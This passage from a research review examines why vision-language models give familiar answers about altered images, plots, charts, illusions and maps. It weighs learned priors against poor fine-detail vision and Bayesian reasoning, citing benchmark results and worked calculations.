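With the hint, o4-mini almost never gave the usual number, but about 79% of its answers were some other wrong number. This is hard to explain if the model had counted the legs correctly and its learned expectation had overridden the count. GPT-4.1's result fits the view better, although some of its gain may come from guessing. About three quarters of the animals have five legs, as does one of the examples, so a model that answered "five" every time would have scored about 75%.

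On part of the benchmark, accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning tokens, then declined. Giving o4-mini tools to crop and enlarge the image raised its accuracy by only about two points, but it used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

### Whether the changes are too small or badly drawn

A skeptic could call these pictures unfair because an extra leg may be thin, partly hidden, or look like a drawing mistake, and a model that misses it has not let expectations override what it sees. Some results suggest that visibility matters. Car logos, which usually take up very little of the picture, were much harder than shoe logos. Models also did better with stars on flags (11.79%) than with stripes (4.52%), perhaps because the stars have space between them.

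Poor drawing cannot explain most of the errors. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on VLMBias, and counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds. Moondream-2B, a small model trained specifically to count, got 74.36% of the animals right, so the extra legs must be reasonably clear. Code generated the flags and game boards, so they contain no drawing mistakes, and the five models did badly on those too. Resizing the images had little effect, although enlarging a picture adds no detail.

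Vo and colleagues also considered whether using Gemini and GPT-4o to make pictures had distorted the results. This is unlikely, because they found the same failures in models from several developers. Lan and colleagues likewise report that a control set of real images was about as hard for Gemini 3.5 Flash as their generated images.

Alternatively, the models may be unable to count legs at all. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals but close to 100% on a comparison set the study calls unbiased. The high score shows that the question itself was not the obstacle, but it does not prove that the models can count, because a model can give an ordinary animal's usual number of legs from memory.

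These controls show only that the change is visible in the pictures, and a general-purpose model might still fail to register it. Vo and colleagues looked inside one small open model, rather than at its answers, and found that the encoder's vectors did distinguish four legs from five.

### Plots of secretly altered data

A test called bluffbench changes the whole image, whereas an extra leg changes only a small part of a picture. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes the test, in which a model writes code to plot some data, receives the resulting image, and describes what the plot shows. The test's designers, who work on data-analysis software at the company Posit, had noticed that models sometimes misdescribed their own plots.

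In 11 of the tasks, the designers secretly altered a well-known dataset. One of these, mtcars, lists the horsepower and fuel efficiency of cars. More powerful cars are normally less efficient. The designers subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest value in the data, so the points on the plot rose instead of falling. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported that efficiency fell as horsepower increased.

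Another 13 tasks use invented data with suggestive names. For example, a dataset on students has columns for weekly study hours and exam scores, but scores hardly depend on study time except for a sudden jump between 20 and 25 hours. The models attempted every task three times.

The first results, from November 2025, closely fit this view. According to Posit (2026), all three models scored below 10% on the famous datasets and between 50% and 65% on the suggestive ones. On plots with neutral names such as "x" and "y", they scored between 67% and 85%. The samples are small, with only 33 answers per model (11 tasks with three attempts each), but the differences are large.

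To find out why models misread plots, Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, had tested newer models on neutral plots by January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92% and GPT-5.2 scored 100%. These models could read simple plots but still failed when a plot contradicted a famous dataset.

The researchers next prompted a second copy of the same model, which had no access to the conversation, to ignore the axis labels and describe only the visual pattern. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, but when the researchers passed them to the first copy as text, it usually questioned or ignored them and reported the expected trend. In one case, the second copy correctly described a falling trend in an altered dataset on diamonds, and the first still reported that larger diamonds cost more.

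This is probably the strongest evidence for the view, because poor vision can't explain why a model would reject a correct written description. Altman and Couch conclude that the errors are "not a vision problem". Someone could still argue that the first copy had good reason to doubt a description that contradicted a dataset it knew well. In that case, its learned expectations did override the evidence, but not necessarily by mistake.

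The researchers also asked the models to write a note about the visual pattern before interpreting the plot. This raised the score on the suggestive datasets to 92% but did not improve it on the famous ones, where the models' prior expectations are presumably stronger.

### How bluffbench scores changed in 2026

Newer models do far better on the altered famous datasets. The best score rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 33% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 67% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and 73% for Claude Fable 5 that June. Fable 5 might have scored higher, because most of its failures came when a safety filter handed the task to an older model. Posit expects a human data scientist to score close to 100%.

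The test has been public since 2025, so newer models may have learned about it in training. Posit (2026) partly ruled this out in July by trying the same trick in new, more realistic conversations, where it mostly no longer worked. Posit then had models transform a dataset themselves and secretly showed them a plot of the original data. The models had good reason to expect a changed plot, but they reliably pointed out that it looked unchanged.

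The successor test, bluffbench2, uses small irregularities instead of strong expectations. A plot might include a few points in a perfectly straight line because someone filled in missing values with a formula. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best scores, at 16%. When the designers made the irregularities more obvious, models usually mentioned them, so Posit attributes the low scores mainly to limited vision. Models were also less likely to notice a problem after adding a fitted line to the plot, which they sometimes did without being told to.

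The view explains the 2025 results on plots much better than the 2026 ones. Current models can usually report a surprising trend if it is clear, and their remaining errors are mostly about detail.

### Charts with new data

Famous datasets and animals produce very strong expectations. In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested less well-known charts. They took 440 questions about published charts, including some maps, and converted each chart into code. They then changed the data and drew ten new versions of each. The question normally stayed the same, and a program calculated the new answer.

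When a model had answered correctly about the original chart, the researchers sorted its answers about the new versions into three groups. A correct update is the right answer for the new chart. A stale prediction repeats the original answer, which is now wrong. A noisy update is a different wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of each, averaged over nine proprietary and six open models. The three rows for each group are the existing benchmarks that supplied the charts.

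| Models and source of charts | Correct update | Noisy update | Stale prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, ChartQA | 92.9 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| Proprietary, CharXiv | 72.6 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| Proprietary, ChartMuseum | 57.9 | 32.7 | 9.4 |
| Open, ChartQA | 85.1 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Open, CharXiv | 47.3 | 37.8 | 14.9 |
| Open, ChartMuseum | 41.0 | 43.2 | 15.8 |

On these charts, models usually changed their answer when the data changed, but the new answer was often wrong. Most failures were noisy updates of this kind. Stale predictions made up between 7% and 28% of the errors, depending on the charts and models, whereas about 77% of the errors in Alzahrani and colleagues' test matched the familiar answer.

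The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the view. A model has probably seen any one of these charts only a few times in training, if at all, and may have no learned expectations about it. A model may also repeat its original answer after the data changes for reasons other than memory. One ChartMuseum question asks which of several "time wasters" takes up the most years of a person's life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its original answer, watching TV, after the data changed, and its explanation fit the original chart better than the new one. But the two charts look much alike, so the model may have misread the new one instead of remembering the old one.

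Jiang and colleagues compared such explanations more systematically for three models. Explanations for stale predictions reused far more claims from the answer about the original chart than explanations for noisy updates did. The researchers say this is consistent with memorization but does not establish it.

Redrawing the charts had not caused the errors. Proprietary models scored 56.7% on the original ChartMuseum charts and 57.1% on redrawn versions with the same data, but 44.7% on versions with new data. With new data, models did best when the answer appeared as text on the chart and worse when they had to compare the marks themselves, which suggests that reading the marks was a large part of the problem.

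### Illusions that are not illusions

Famous optical illusions offer another way to test a model's expectations against what a picture shows. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles appear to differ in size because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models on pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain no trick, such as circles that really differ in size and lines that really are crooked. Many of the models still treated these pictures as illusions, which suggests that they had recognized the type of picture and repeated its usual explanation.

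The illusions in VLMBias produced a similar result in 2025. The five models averaged 78.02% accuracy on the original illusions and 23.74% on versions altered to reverse the correct answer. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, scoring 92.17% on the originals and 5.05% on the altered versions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered versions. All the questions required a yes or a no, so a general preference for one of these answers could account for part of the gap.

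Newer models may have largely overcome this tendency. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested Claude Haiku and Sonnet models, with and without extended reasoning. When one side of a figure really was 10% larger, Haiku without reasoning chose that side 77% of the time, and the other three setups chose it at least 99% of the time.

In the same study, the models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked about the physical facts of a real illusion, the models gave the illusory answer at most 13% of the time. When asked how it appeared, they gave that answer 71% to 89% of the time, even when the question had already stated the truth. This is not necessarily an error, since a person might also say that the circles look unequal while knowing that they are the same. Some apparent errors in earlier tests with less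 careful wording may have been answers about how the image looked rather than about the physical facts.

### From legs to coastlines

Counting legs may be harder than reading a coastline. To count, a model has to find every leg and keep track of the total. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. To answer whether there is land at a red dot, a model only has to read the map at one place, though it can still fail to find the dot or to match the map's color there to land or sea.

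A model's prior expectations are probably also weaker for coastlines than for dogs' legs. Training text repeats in many forms that dogs have four legs, and the same number applies to nearly every mammal. Writers seldom describe long, irregular coastlines in detail, so a model may have no firm expectation about an unnamed stretch. The comparison with legs is closer for a famous peninsula, which writers mention often.

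In some ways, bluffbench is a better guide. Describing a trend, like describing a coast, involves overall shape, and current models usually notice when a familiar trend reverses. They might likewise notice if Florida were missing from a map of the United States. A small cape is more like the irregularities in bluffbench2, and models might miss it even on a map of an unfamiliar place.

The tests with backgrounds and titles suggest that labels could matter. If someone erases a peninsula but leaves its name in the sea, the name may make the model more likely to give the familiar answer. Removing the surroundings helped with logos, but it is less practical on a map because the surroundings show which place the question is about.

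The invented grids suggest that a model might also overlook an unusual inlet because the coast on both sides of it is straight, and so report a straight shore. If the inlet had been added to a map of a real coast, this error would look exactly like an answer from memory. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding the same inlet to maps of a real coast and an invented one. If learned expectations are the main cause, models should miss the inlet much more often on the real coast, and most often on famous coasts.

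## The view that models see fine spatial detail poorly

If a model missed an added inlet as often on an invented coast as on a real one, its knowledge of the real coast would not be the cause. The simplest explanation would be that it cannot make out the inlet. On this view, models answer from memory because they get too little usable detail from the image to contradict the familiar coastline.

"Seeing" here covers every step up to the point where the language model can use a detail, from resizing the image to reading the encoder's vectors. Failures at different steps can't be told apart from the model's answers alone.

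### Simple shapes

The best-known evidence for this view is *Vision language models are blind* (2024), which introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks that use lines, circles, letters and other simple shapes and require almost no knowledge of the world. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expected people to score 100%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with circles and pentagons listed separately.

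| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the points where two lines cross | 33.33 | 56.84 | 75.36 |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.00 | 86.70 | 93.62 |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.77 | 79.36 | 87.88 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.00 | 39.44 | 66.46 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.00 | 30.99 | 77.71 |
| Count nested squares | 25.00 | 74.99 | 92.08 |
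| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55 | 47.35 | 74.26 |
| Count the paths between two subway stations | 33.33 | 48.90 | 58.19 |

Most models did much better when there was more space between the shapes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% when the researchers moved the circles apart. It could evidently interpret the question and count, but made errors when the circles overlapped. On the subway maps, its accuracy was 93.33% when one path connected the two stations and 22.91% when there were three.

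When models named the wrong letter, they usually chose one next to the circled letter, as if they could locate the circle only roughly. On an altered map, a similar error could lead a model to place the red dot on the nearby shore instead of in the painted sea. The model would then report land, which is also the familiar answer, without having used its memory of the coast.

Much of the difficulty may lie in how the language model uses the encoder's vectors. Enlarging the two-circle images from 384 to 1,155 pixels on each side tripled the width of the gaps in pixels but made little difference, so image size does not seem to have been the main problem. The classifiers that the same researchers trained on the vectors of two small open models solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so those encoders had recorded the necessary detail. A larger language model also did better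 with the same type of encoder. The LLaVA-OneVision model with 72 billion parameters named the circled letter 44.71% of the time, compared with 9.78% for the one with 0.5 billion.

All four commercial models are long out of date. The newest published BlindTest score appears to be for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 72.75%. A version of that model that reasons at length before answering did no better, at 71.59%.

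Current models would probably score higher. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a broader test of weaknesses in multimodal models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66% to 84% across three groups of tasks, beating Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21 to 31 percentage points in each. But the test also covers language and general knowledge, so these gains are only indirect evidence of better vision.

### Rotated pictures and maps

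Models can also misjudge the orientation of a whole picture. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) showed models 350 photographs, each in four orientations, and asked how far each had been rotated counterclockwise. The table shows accuracy in percent on a subset of 50.

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
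| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

People's scores are high partly because the researchers discarded photographs that most of the human evaluators got wrong. Even so, the models have a clear weakness in telling the two sideways positions apart, though they recognized upright photographs and most upside-down ones. GPT-5 averaged 50% on the sideways positions, the score expected if it could tell that a photograph was on its side but had to guess which way.

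Further training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on upside-down photographs from 5% to about 80%, but whenever the model improved on one sideways position, it got worse on the other.

This could matter for a map scanned sideways. If north is on the left and the model treats right as north, it will swap north with south and east with west. It could then put a bay on the wrong shore even if it traces the coastline perfectly.

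Models may do worse on south-up maps than on upside-down photographs. In a photograph, people, furniture and the sky show which way is up. On a south-up map, the labels are usually upright, so the only signs of its orientation may be a north arrow and the geography. Niu and colleagues left out pictures that look much the same from every side, such as a tabletop seen from above, and an unlabeled map of an unfamiliar place may be more like those. They also suggest that models treat upright as the default because most of their training images are upright. Models may treat north-up as the default for maps for the same reason.

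### Errors on ordinary maps

If models often misread unaltered maps, an error on an altered map is weaker evidence that the model relied on memory instead of the image. Wei and colleagues found many such misreadings in tests with anonymous counties, and three other studies found them on maps of real places.

*m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026) tested whether models can match a map to a street scene. Each question combines a north-up overhead map of an intersection with a photograph taken there, and the model has to choose which of two to seven marked directions the camera was facing. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 65.2%, and GPT-5 scored 57.2%. Guessing would give about 31%.

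An expert who had helped create the dataset scored 95%, but eight other attentive participants averaged 72.0%, only about seven points above the best model. The gap was wider on the one-third of questions that took people longest, where they scored 63% and Gemini scored 50%.

Shin and colleagues attribute the errors in m2sv more to how models reason about difficult scenes than to missing visual information. Models often identified the landmarks correctly but then confused left with right when relating the photograph to the map, or used unreliable clues such as shadows.

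*CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) includes a task closer to the question about the red dot. It puts a colored marker at a road intersection on ordinary street maps and asks models to name the two roads. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 60.0% of the time, OpenAI's o1 42.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23.2%. Gemini's accuracy rose from 47.1% on the widest view to 73.8% on the closest. Some of these errors may come from misreading road names, and a question about land or sea would not require reading any. Still, a model that cannot reliably locate a marker may also misjudge which side of a shoreline it is on.

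Ung and colleagues also examined half of the wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave when asked to list places of a certain type, such as restaurants. Each model invented a place only once or twice. Far more often, the models misread a name or assigned a place to the wrong type.

*FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 harder questions about maps from public documents such as planning reports and geological surveys, and most of them require comparing two or more maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.20% and GPT-5 37.20%, while people averaged 84.87%. On questions about shared borders, the three commercial models scored between 25% and 34%, compared with 89% for people. The researchers had discarded questions that a model could answer without the map, so memory probably helped little.

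Pyo and colleagues sorted Gemini's errors on questions that all the annotators had agreed on. The largest group, 25.61%, involved misinterpreting the legend. Another 23.78% came from failing to match up different maps, and 16.46% from confusing spatial relations, such as treating a region that only touched another as inside it. Invented content accounted for 1.20%.

Neither CartoMapQA nor FRIEDA counted how many wrong answers matched what a model's priors might suggest, so neither can rule out that priors influenced the errors. They do show that models from 2025 made many errors on maps when there was no obvious familiar answer to give. However, few of these errors were clearly about fine detail, and a simple question about one stretch of coast should be easier than the questions in either paper.

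### How a small bay can disappear

A small change to a coastline may take up very little of the input that a model receives. Suppose a map is 1,366 pixels wide and 768 high, the size used in CartoMapQA, and shows an area 400 kilometers across. Someone then fills in a bay that is 5 kilometers wide and 3 kilometers deep. Its width on the map is:

bay width in pixels = image width in pixels × bay width in km ÷ map width in km

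= 1,366 × 5 ÷ 400 ≈ 17 pixels

Qwen3-VL cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) calculates the number of visual tokens by dividing the image's area in pixels by 16 × 16 × 4, because each token combines four patches. This map becomes about 1,024 tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The bay measures about 17 by 10 pixels, so its area is about a sixth of a token's square and one six-thousandth of the map.

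The next table shows how the result changes with the size of the image and the area it covers.

| Image width (pixels) | Area shown (km across) | Width of the bay (pixels) | Width in patches | Width in visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 683 | 400 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,366 | 400 | 17 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,366 | 100 | 68 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,366 | 50 | 137 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

Halving the image's width leaves the bay only half a patch wide, while a closer view spreads it over several tokens. If the bay crosses the edge of a patch, the evidence of the change is split between two or more vectors. Compressed formats such as JPEG can also blur thin lines before the image reaches the model.

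A bay smaller than one square can still affect that square's token, but whether the token records the bay's outline depends on training. *Vision language models are blind* suggests that encoders may not capture exact sizes and positions, which are hard to describe in words. In most models, the encoder also processes the image before the question has any influence, so a question about the bay cannot make it encode the bay in more detail.

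Developers have tried to preserve more detail. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes taking vectors from three levels of the encoder, not just the last, and adding them to the first three layers of the language model. This gives the language model simpler visual features as well as more abstract ones. It should help with coastlines, but the design alone does not show how small a bay the model can detect.

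### Why poor vision could produce familiar answers

The main objection to this view is that poor vision alone should produce scattered errors, but most of the errors that Alzahrani and colleagues recorded matched the familiar answer, as did most errors on VLMBias.

But a model that misses a change need not guess at random. It may have a strong expectation, and nothing it gets from the image contradicts it. Suppose a model detects a change with probability s and always answers correctly when it does. When it misses the change, it gives the ordinary answer with probability p. Then:

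accuracy = s

prior-following rate = (1 − s) × p

share of errors that match the ordinary answer = p

The last quantity does not depend on s. If the prior is strong, nearly all errors match the familiar answer, whether the model misses one change in ten or nine in ten.

The same scores can therefore have very different explanations. The invented model from the start answered 20 of 100 altered maps correctly, gave the ordinary answer for 70 and said something else for 10. It may have missed the change on 80 maps and filled in the familiar coast on 70 of them. Or it may have detected the change on 90 maps, but its expectations overrode the visual evidence on 70. A sharper view of the coast would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

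BlindTest contains a natural example of poor vision combined with a strong prior. Its overlapping circles look like the five Olympic rings, although *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes the test as one in which models cannot rely on language priors. When there were more than five circles and Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted them, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Its accuracy at counting overlapping pentagons was also only 24.17%, so it had trouble with overlapping shapes in general. Across the models, wrong answers of "five" were much less common for pentagons, which do not resemble a famous logo.

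Gemini's result fits this explanation less well. Moving the circles apart consistently helped the other three commercial models, but Gemini still struggled to count more than six. The researchers attribute this to its bias toward the Olympic logo, which would mean the prior affected its answers even when the circles were easy to see. Gemini may also simply have been unable to count that many shapes.

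The combined explanation also fits the VLMBias test without backgrounds, in which models often still miscounted the parts after they stopped giving the familiar answer.

Poor vision still cannot explain why models in bluffbench rejected accurate written descriptions of their plots. With maps, once the missing bay is big enough for the model to detect, familiar answers should become rare if poor vision is the main cause, but remain common if learned expectations override the image.

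## The view that relying on prior knowledge is often reasonable

On a third view, the familiar answer is often the best one available, rather than a failure as in the first two explanations. A reader who can't quite make out a stretch of coast, but has good reason to think the map is ordinary, should describe the ordinary coast. This will sometimes be wrong, but the reader could be wrong more often by trusting every faint impression of a missing peninsula.

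### Perception as inference

The idea is much older than AI. In 1867 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described seeing as "unconscious inference". According to *Predictions not commands*, a paper on how the brain controls movement, Helmholtz thought that signals from the retina could differ only in hue, intensity and position, yet people see objects at definite distances. He concluded that the brain must work out what caused those signals.

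The brain needs expectations to interpret a flat image, because many different scenes could produce the same one. For example, people expect light to come from overhead and faces to bulge outward, according to *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children*. These expectations are usually right, but they can mislead. In the hollow-mask illusion, healthy viewers look at a face with its depth reversed and still see a normal one, as *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia* explains. People with good eyesight make this mistake, which is much like a prior-following error.

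Later researchers restated Helmholtz's idea using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief in light of new evidence. In the simplest version, the updated belief is a compromise between expectation and evidence, and *Can Bayesian Theories of Autism Spectrum Disorder Help Improve Clinical Practice?* notes that the more precise of the two dominates. Suppose a reader remembers that a cape is 20 kilometers long, with a typical error of 2 kilometers, and the map seems to show 10 kilometers. If the typical error in reading the map is 4 kilometers, the best estimate is:

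(20 ÷ 2² + 10 ÷ 4²) ÷ (1 ÷ 2² + 1 ÷ 4²) = 18 km

If the reader can measure the map to within half a kilometer, the estimate falls to about 10.6 kilometers. The reader should rely more on prior knowledge when the input is noisier, and *Color Modulates Feature Integration* describes human vision the same way.

This calculation assumes that memory and map describe the same cape. If someone has shortened the cape on the map, 18 kilometers is the wrong length for the map. A careful reader therefore also has to consider how likely it is that someone altered the map.

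Researchers disagree about whether the brain works this way. *Perception and Reality* calls the Bayesian approach the most popular way to treat vision as statistical inference, but argues for a different account. The dispute matters little here, because Bayes' theorem also shows what a careful reader should conclude, however the reader processes information.

It makes some sense for a vision-language model to rely on prior knowledge when a picture is unclear. In training, the usual description of an unclear picture is normally the best prediction of the accompanying text. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will weigh the evidence in a new picture well.

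### How often a report of a missing peninsula is right

Suppose a reader reports that a peninsula is missing 90% of the time when it is missing, and 2% of the time when it is present. These numbers are invented, but they describe a fairly good reader. If r is the share of maps on which the peninsula is missing, the chance that a report of "missing" is right is:

0.9 × r ÷ (0.9 × r + 0.02 × (1 − r))

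The table shows what this means for 100,000 maps. In the last row, false reports are much rarer.

| Altered maps | False reports on ordinary maps | Correct reports | False reports | Chance that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 2% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If the reader wrongly reports 2% of ordinary maps as altered, and only 1 map in 1,000 is altered, its false reports outnumber its correct ones by about 22 to 1 because nearly all the maps are ordinary. At that false-report rate, a report is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 1 map in 46 is altered.

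If 1 in 1,000 maps lacked the peninsula, someone who ignored the map and always said the peninsula was there would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the reader who looked and reported every impression. If 1 in 10 lacked it, looking would be better, at 97.2% against 90%. These percentages give all errors equal weight, although missing a real change may be far worse than a false alarm.

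The same arithmetic affects how to interpret the tests. Half of the images in a paired test are altered, and in most of VLMBias nearly all are, so a habit that works well on everyday pictures can score close to zero there. The habit would also produce confident errors, because anyone who believes altered pictures are rare has good reason to feel sure of the usual answer. The high confidence that Vo and colleagues recorded alongside low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against this view.

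The last row of the table shows a limit of this defense. Few readers would report that a large peninsula was missing from a sharp map when it was actually there. When false reports are that rare, even a reader who expects 999 out of 1,000 maps to be ordinary should believe what the map shows. Relying on prior knowledge can therefore justify a familiar answer when a change is small or blurred, but rarely when it is obvious.

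Checking the map again can also help. If the two checks are independent, two reports of "missing" raise the chance from 4% to 67%. But a reader who looks twice at the same blurred patch may make the same mistake twice, so a closer view of the coast is more useful.

Nobody knows exactly what share of maps are altered, and that share may be the wrong number to use, because people tend to ask about things that look odd. Someone who puts a red dot in open water and asks whether it is on land probably has a reason, so the map is more likely than most to be altered. A warning in the prompt should also raise that likelihood, at least for a reader who weighs it properly.

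### What the map shows and what is there

The strongest objection to this view is that "What does this map show?" is a question about the picture, so knowledge of the world should not decide the answer. Many 17th-century maps show California as an island. Readers today know that it isn't, but an accurate description of one of these maps still has to say that the map shows it as an island.

Prior knowledge can still help with reading a smudged line, because most maps roughly match the real coast. Once the line is legible, the real coast has no bearing on what the map shows. The calculation above therefore applies to questions about the picture only when it is unclear what someone drew, and it doesn't justify answering as if a clearly drawn line matched the real coast when it doesn't.

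Some questions about a map are meant as questions about the world. A sailor who asks whether there is land ahead wants to know about the sea, so a model that relies on prior knowledge over an unusual map may give the better answer. When a question could be about either the map or the world, the model can answer both by saying that the map shows open water where there is normally a peninsula. To do this, it has to detect the change.

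This also applies to bluffbench. Even if the models had good reason to doubt what the altered plots showed, their task was to describe the plots, so they should have stated those doubts alongside an accurate description.

### One model with two opposite failures

If models used prior knowledge sensibly, they would set it aside for questions about the picture and use it for questions about the world. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing or Knowing?* and found failures in both directions. In one example, a model is told to consider only an altered picture of a horse, but still answers that a horse has four legs. In another, the model is shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, but answers that the outside of a watermelon is red. Golovanevsky and colleagues found the same kind of error when they asked about strawberries.

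The researchers built a test called WhatIfVis with 3,049 samples. Each sample pairs an altered picture with a question that has two possible answers, one from the picture and one from general knowledge. About half of the samples (1,537) concern place, time or surroundings, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The others are about relative size (773), counts (390), colors (282) and relative weight (67).

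The researchers ask every question twice, once with the instruction to consider only the image and once with the instruction to ignore it. They then compare the log-likelihoods of the two answers, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to them. For the Eiffel Tower, the model passes if both of these are true:

log p(desert | consider only the image) > log p(cityscape | consider only the image)

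log p(cityscape | ignore the image) > log p(desert | ignore the image)

This method doesn't penalize a model for writing "emerald" where the answer key has "green". A model that ranked the answers at random would pass 25% of the time. The six small open models tested averaged 14.7%.

The models could score below chance because the instruction rarely changed which answer they preferred. Li and colleagues report how often the models ranked the right answer first under each instruction, and from these averages we can calculate how often they preferred the same answer under both. The table gives the results in percent. In the last two rows, a sentence states the unusual fact in place of a picture.

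| Evidence and models | Right both times | Answer from the evidence both times | Usual answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, original models | 14.7 | 31.0 | 54.2 |
| Picture, fine-tuned models | 52.7 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| Sentence, original models | 43.4 | 30.5 | 26.1 |
| Sentence, fine-tuned models | 86.3 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

With pictures, the original models kept the same preference in about 85% of cases. The preferred answer was more often than not the usual one, but in nearly a third of all cases it was the one from the picture. The models tended to follow the picture for color and size, and their prior knowledge for counts, weight and surroundings.

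Relying on prior knowledge is hard to call reasonable inference when the instruction makes clear which source to use. Without such an instruction, a careful reader might doubt a picture of the Eiffel Tower in a desert.

The models also seem to have had the relevant visual information. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to redraw pictures from the image vectors in the last layer of three of these models. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add extra legs on its own. For altered animals from VLMBias, the redrawn pictures showed the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases, although the models answered almost none of the questions about these animals correctly. This shows that another network could recover the detail, but not that the language model could use it. The researchers also deliberately chose coarse features, so the result may not apply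 to a small bay.

Fine-tuning the models on 1,136 samples about place, time and surroundings raised their average score from 14.7% to 52.7%. Scores on color questions improved greatly even though the training included none, while scores on counts and weight improved least. On a stricter measure, which requires the model to write the expected answer under both instructions, the average rose from 8.2% to 35.9%. The models could evidently learn to choose between the picture and their prior knowledge, at least for features that are easy to see.

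### The same facts as text and as an image

The sentences in WhatIfVis influenced the models more than the pictures did. When instructed to use the evidence, the original models ranked the answer it supported first 73.9% of the time with sentences and 45.7% with pictures. A sensible reader would also trust a plain statement more than a picture that was hard to interpret. But the sentence contains the answer in words, so it may just have been easier for the models to use.

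A fairer comparison gives a model the same words as text and as an image. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, did this with 13 models and two sets of questions. They first asked each question five times without any evidence and kept those that a model always answered the same way. They then gave the model a passage that supported a different answer, either as text or as an image of that text. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer all three times it was asked.

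Nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text on both sets of questions, although the difference was small for most of the open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest preference for images, at 32 percentage points on one set and 20 on the other, compared with 11 and 3 for GPT-5.4. The two LLaVA models consistently preferred text. A reader who cared only about content and legibility would have no reason to trust a picture of a passage more than the passage itself.

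The researchers also gave the models two passages at once, one as text and one as an image, each supporting a different wrong answer. The order of the passages often mattered more than their form. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favored whichever passage came second. Reversing the order switched the overall preference between text and image for 8 models on that set and 6 on the other. The order of two passages isn't evidence of which one is true, so this behavior is hard to defend as sensible weighing.

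When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, in views of 336 by 336 pixels, its preference moved from images to text and ended up close to LLaVA's. If the smaller views made the words in the images harder to read, it was reasonable for the model to rely on them less.

All of these images showed plain text. On a map, the closest equivalents are the title, labels and notes, so the study is only indirect evidence of how models treat a coastline.

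### Flags from the wrong country

Following the picture more closely would not solve the problem by itself, because a picture can contain misleading cues. For *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) collected pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They added a flag, a landmark or both from another country, so a plate of adobo might appear with a Brazilian flag. The test has 5,451 images, including the originals. Models had to name the object and its country of origin.

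In some images the researchers pasted the flag or landmark into a corner, at no more than a fifth of the picture's width or height. In others, an image generator placed the object in a new scene. Accuracy fell by 8.43 points on average with pasted images and 17.34 with generated ones. The second figure is harder to interpret, because the generator redrew the object too and may have made it less recognizable. Pasted flags lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 points, and pasted landmarks by up to 6.9.

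The size of the effect also depended on which country's flag was used. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three models named the right country, and how many of their errors named the flag's country. The figures come from the preprint *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) and cover only pasted flags.

| Model | No flag | Flag of a distant country | Flag of a nearby country | Errors naming the nearby country |
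|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 64.5 | 49.8 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.5 | 34.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 31.3 | 91.7 |

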